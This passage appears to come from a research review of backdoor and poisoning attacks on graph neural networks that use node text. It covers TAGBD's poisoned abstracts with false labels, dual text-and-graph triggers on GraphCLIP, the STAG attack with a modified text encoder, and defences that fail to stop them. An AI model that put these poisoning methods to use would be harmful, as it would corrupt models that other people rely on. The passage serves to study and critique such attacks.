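Luo and colleagues' attack, TAGBD, changes only the text of training nodes, not the links. The attacker can see the training graph but doesn't know which GNN the victim will train on it. TAGBD first looks for nodes that a surrogate GNN classifies with low confidence, since these are easier to move to another class. It then generates poison text, using a second stand-in GNN (the shadow model) to check whether the text still works after message passing. The new text either replaces a node's original text or is added after it.

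The attacker also gives every poisoned node the target label. This is a strong assumption, because someone who can edit a profile or an abstract can't always choose its label.

The false labels probably help the model learn the trigger. In the two-cue example from the section on training, the size of each step was proportional to $1/(1+e^m)$, where $m$ is the margin. This factor is 0.12 for a correctly labelled paper with a margin of 2, but about four times as large, 0.5, for a paper that the model is unsure about, whose margin is near 0. All the poisoned papers train the model to connect the trigger with the same class, and hardly any clean papers contain the trigger and counteract this.

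Luo and colleagues tested TAGBD on Cora, PubMed and Arxiv, and normally poisoned 1% of the unlabelled training nodes. These are the results without a defence:

| Dataset | Accuracy of a normal model | Text replaced: success | Text replaced: clean accuracy | Text added: success | Text added: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.82% | 100.00% | 86.72% | 99.63% | 86.72% |
| PubMed | 81.56% | 99.59% | 93.05% | 98.59% | 93.05% |
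| Arxiv | 57.27% | 99.52% | 59.74% | 96.47% | 64.71% |

The poisoning rate understates the attack because it is a share of all nodes, not just the labelled ones. Luo and colleagues say that a 1% rate on Cora is about 27 papers. Each of these papers receives a label, and only about 10% of the nodes had labels to begin with, so they make up roughly a tenth of the labelled examples. The attack needed a smaller share on the larger datasets, where replacing the text worked almost every time with about 20 poisoned nodes on PubMed and 200 on Arxiv, or between 1% and 2% of the labelled nodes.

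The poisoned models' clean accuracy is about 9 points higher than the normal model's on Cora and 11 points higher on PubMed, and Luo and colleagues don't explain why. Mislabelling some training papers should not make a model so much better at classifying ordinary ones, so the figures may come from different training conditions. In a separate test on Arxiv, a GCN trained on replaced texts had a clean accuracy of 86.35%, compared with 59.74% in the main results. The claim that the backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy depends on this comparison between poisoned and normal models, though the high success rates do not.

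The poisoned data also worked on GNNs other than the one the attacker used, so the attacker doesn't need to know the target model's architecture. On Arxiv, Luo and colleagues trained five types of GNN, including one designed to resist attacks. The attack's success rate ranged from 98.89% to 99.62% with replaced text and from 91.94% to 99.15% with added text.

### Replacing text or adding to it

Replacing a text gives the attacker more control than adding to it, but the result reads less naturally. Luo and colleagues measured naturalness with perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. In one test on Cora, replaced texts had a perplexity of 175, compared with 95 for texts with an addition.

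Their example of a replaced Cora abstract repeats the phrase "dozens of arguments for the elimination of algorithms" six times, which a human reader would notice. The example of added text is also close to nonsense, though it follows a normal abstract.

The added text can also be long. Success was lower with 32 or 64 tokens and rose sharply at 128, which is roughly 100 English words. The average text in this version of Cora has 138 words.

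Two defences had little effect on the attack in most cases. Prune removes links between nodes with dissimilar features, and OD removes outliers. When the attack replaced text, its success rate never fell below 99.7% under either defence. When it added text, the rate stayed above 95% except on Arxiv, where OD reduced it to 81.61%. By comparison, Prune reduced the success rate of GTA, a backdoor that uses a small group of added nodes as its trigger, from 92.55% to 0.25% on Cora.

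Luo and colleagues chose these two defences because both target suspicious graph structure, and TAGBD doesn't change the structure. They didn't test a defence that filters out unnatural text, which would be the obvious one to try against repetitive abstracts.

Further tests on Arxiv removed parts of TAGBD to see which ones mattered. Choosing nodes at random lowered the success rate with added text from 93.2% to 79.4%. Generating the text without information from the graph lowered it to 76.3%. Removing the requirement that poison text resemble the original hardly changed the success rate, but it raised perplexity from about 102 to 154. So the graph helps an attacker choose effective text even when the attack changes no links.

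The results don't include a test of the triggers on a model trained without poisoned data. The two example texts contain no obvious evidence for their target class, case-based methods. This suggests that the model learned an artificial cue, but two examples aren't enough to show how much of the success rate came from the planted rule.

### Triggers in both text and graph

Xue, Lai and colleagues (2025) give a reason to run that test in *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors*. They attacked GraphCLIP, a model that compares a node's neighbourhood with written descriptions of the possible classes. Users can adapt it to a new task with a "prompt", here a learned vector added to the node features. The attacker trains a prompt with a backdoor and offers it to others. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker changes a node's text and links the node to one or more added nodes, whose texts come from the existing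 graph.

In one test on Cora with very few labelled examples, the attack succeeded 94.35% of the time, and clean accuracy fell only from 70.66% to 68.87%. A language model wrote the text triggers to resemble the target class, and Xue and colleagues found that the attack succeeded more often when the new text alone was more likely to lead to that class. Some of the attack's success may therefore come from misleading evidence that would also affect a clean model.

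Attackers face extra difficulties with graph foundation models, which learn from many graphs before users adapt them to a task. According to *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025), earlier backdoor attacks on GNNs relied on three assumptions: that the attacker knows the labels of the final task, that the graphs used for training and for the final task come from the same domain, and that nobody changes the model after the attack.

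A text trigger may also not be enough to backdoor a model that learns to match each node's graph vector to its text vector. In *Trojaning the Alignment*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) adapted existing backdoors to three such models on four datasets. A graph-side backdoor succeeded 42.12% of the time on average, and a text-side one 10.78%. Both often reduced accuracy on clean data as well. On Cora, the graph-side backdoor reduced GraphCLIP's clean accuracy from 67.3% to 13.8%, so the model would have failed an ordinary test.

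The STAG attack combines a phrase in the node's text with a group of added nodes, and trains both to make the model predict the target class. It succeeded at least 92.4% of the time in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. On Cora with GraphCLIP, its success rate was 93.2% and clean accuracy was 68.3%.

Lin and colleagues also measured how often a node's graph vector in GraphCLIP was closer to the description of the target class than to that of its true class. This happened for 6% of nodes after clean training, 6% with only the graph trigger, 5% with only the text trigger, and 97% with both. Their explanation is that a clean text pulls the graph vector back towards the true class, while a text trigger alone doesn't move the graph vector that the model uses for its prediction.

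This doesn't contradict the success of TAGBD's text-only attack, because TAGBD's poison text becomes part of the GNN's input features and its attacker also falsifies the labels. Lin and colleagues' attacker leaves the labels unchanged but has other advantages. STAG uses a poisoning rate of 40%, and the attacker supplies the victim with a secretly modified text encoder.

### Poisoning without a trigger

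Other poisoning attacks only try to make a model less accurate. They have no trigger to add or omit, so it is harder to tell what the model has learned from them. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) tested 24 models that combined eight ways of producing node features from language models with three types of GNN, and compared them with GNNs that used older features, such as word counts. The four datasets included papers from 2023 or later, which most of the language models were unlikely to have seen in pretraining.

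The experiments used six attacks on links and three on text. The text attacks added typos, replaced words or rewrote sentences in the training texts, and were designed to preserve the meaning.

Language-model features generally made the GNNs more accurate after the link attacks. In one attack on PubMed, Nettack changed five links for each target node. A GCN with older features then classified 70.93% of the targets correctly, compared with 84.76% for a GCN with features from TAPE, which uses explanations written by GPT-3.5 as well as the original text. The relative drop in accuracy was 20.74% with the older features and 6.18% with TAPE, so TAPE's advantage was not due only to higher accuracy before the attack.

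The evidence that the newer models better resist poisoned text is weaker. Ma, Wang and Yan conclude that they do, and the newer models were usually more accurate under these attacks. But under MAYA, the attack that rewrites sentences, the GCN with older features had a relative drop in accuracy of only 0.78% on PubMed. Six of the eight language-model versions had larger drops. The drop was 4.65% with features from E5-Large, a small language model fine-tuned on the dataset.

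Overall, text poisoning did much less damage than link poisoning. The budgets are hard to compare because the text attacks changed only the training texts, which belong to 10% of the nodes, and left the test texts clean.

TAGBD also corrupts training texts, but its changes are all paired with one class, and the attacker shows the model the same kind of text again at test time. If 27 poisoned papers each push a weight by one unit in the same direction, the total is 27. If each pushes up or down at random, the typical total is only $\sqrt{27}$, or about 5. Small losses from unsystematic text changes therefore don't show that a model would resist a backdoor.

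A defence that works against one kind of poisoning can fail against the other. Ma, Wang and Yan countered Mettack, a strong link attack, by removing links between nodes with dissimilar language-model vectors. This raised the accuracy of a GCN with TAPE features on PubMed from 84.91% to 94.23%, slightly above its accuracy on clean data. When Luo and colleagues used a similar defence, Prune, against TAGBD with replaced text, the attack still succeeded 99.85% of the time on PubMed.

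### Combining separate text and link attacks

Ma, Wang and Yan also trained models on graphs in which both the text and the links were poisoned. They designed the text and link edits separately, so the two were not matched. The table compares the percentage points of accuracy lost to each attack alone and to both together. The text attack is MAYA, the link attack is Mettack with 20% of the links changed, and the model is a GCN.

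| Features and dataset | Text only | Links only | Sum of the two | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, Cora | 0.48 | 6.42 | 6.90 | 6.67 |
| TAPE, Cora | −0.81 | 3.72 | 2.91 | 3.34 |
| E5-Large, Cora | 1.03 | 3.81 | 4.84 | 4.09 |
| Weighted word counts, PubMed | 0.67 | 12.09 | 12.76 | 12.82 |
| TAPE, PubMed | 1.37 | 8.21 | 9.58 | 11.88 |
| E5-Large, PubMed | 4.33 | 8.35 | 12.68 | 15.98 |

On PubMed, the joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses by 2.3 points for TAPE and 3.3 for E5-Large, although the two attacks didn't target a common class. This fits the earlier point that the joint loss can exceed the sum without matched edits. The other differences are under one point and could be chance, since the results are averages of five runs with no measure of variation.

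On Cora, adding a text attack to a link attack raised TAPE's accuracy in five of nine combinations. The largest gain was 1.51 points, from 70.82% to 72.33%, when an attack that replaced words followed DICE, which removes links within classes and adds links between them. Ma, Wang and Yan take this as a sign of TAPE's robustness, and suggest that altered texts could add variety to the training data. However, most of the gains were below half a point, and TAPE lost accuracy in all nine combinations on PubMed.

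### Planted cues and ordinary data

TAGBD shows that a GNN can learn to follow a textual cue from a few dozen examples. The version that adds text is better evidence of a shortcut because it keeps the original abstract and all the real links. A normal model classifies most Cora papers correctly from that information, but the poisoned model assigned almost every paper with a trigger to the target class.

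This doesn't show that ordinary training data contain equally powerful cues. The attacker searched for text that would work, attached it to one label and made sure it had almost no counterexamples. Real words are less consistent. If "genetic" appears in 30 training papers and six of them are not about genetic algorithms, those six help keep the model from relying on the word completely. A model can still learn such a shortcut by memorising the exceptions, as Puli and colleagues showed for artificial data, but an attacker would have to find the word first. A word that goes with one field in real papers is also often genuine evidence of that field.

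Researchers could look for equally exploitable cues in ordinary data by training a model on clean data and searching for short additions that make it assign most papers to one class. Human readers would then check that the additions don't change a paper's real field. If the same additions worked on models trained on a different random sample of papers, the cue would probably come from the data and not from one training run. The success rate of a planted trigger on the same dataset would be a useful upper benchmark for these additions.
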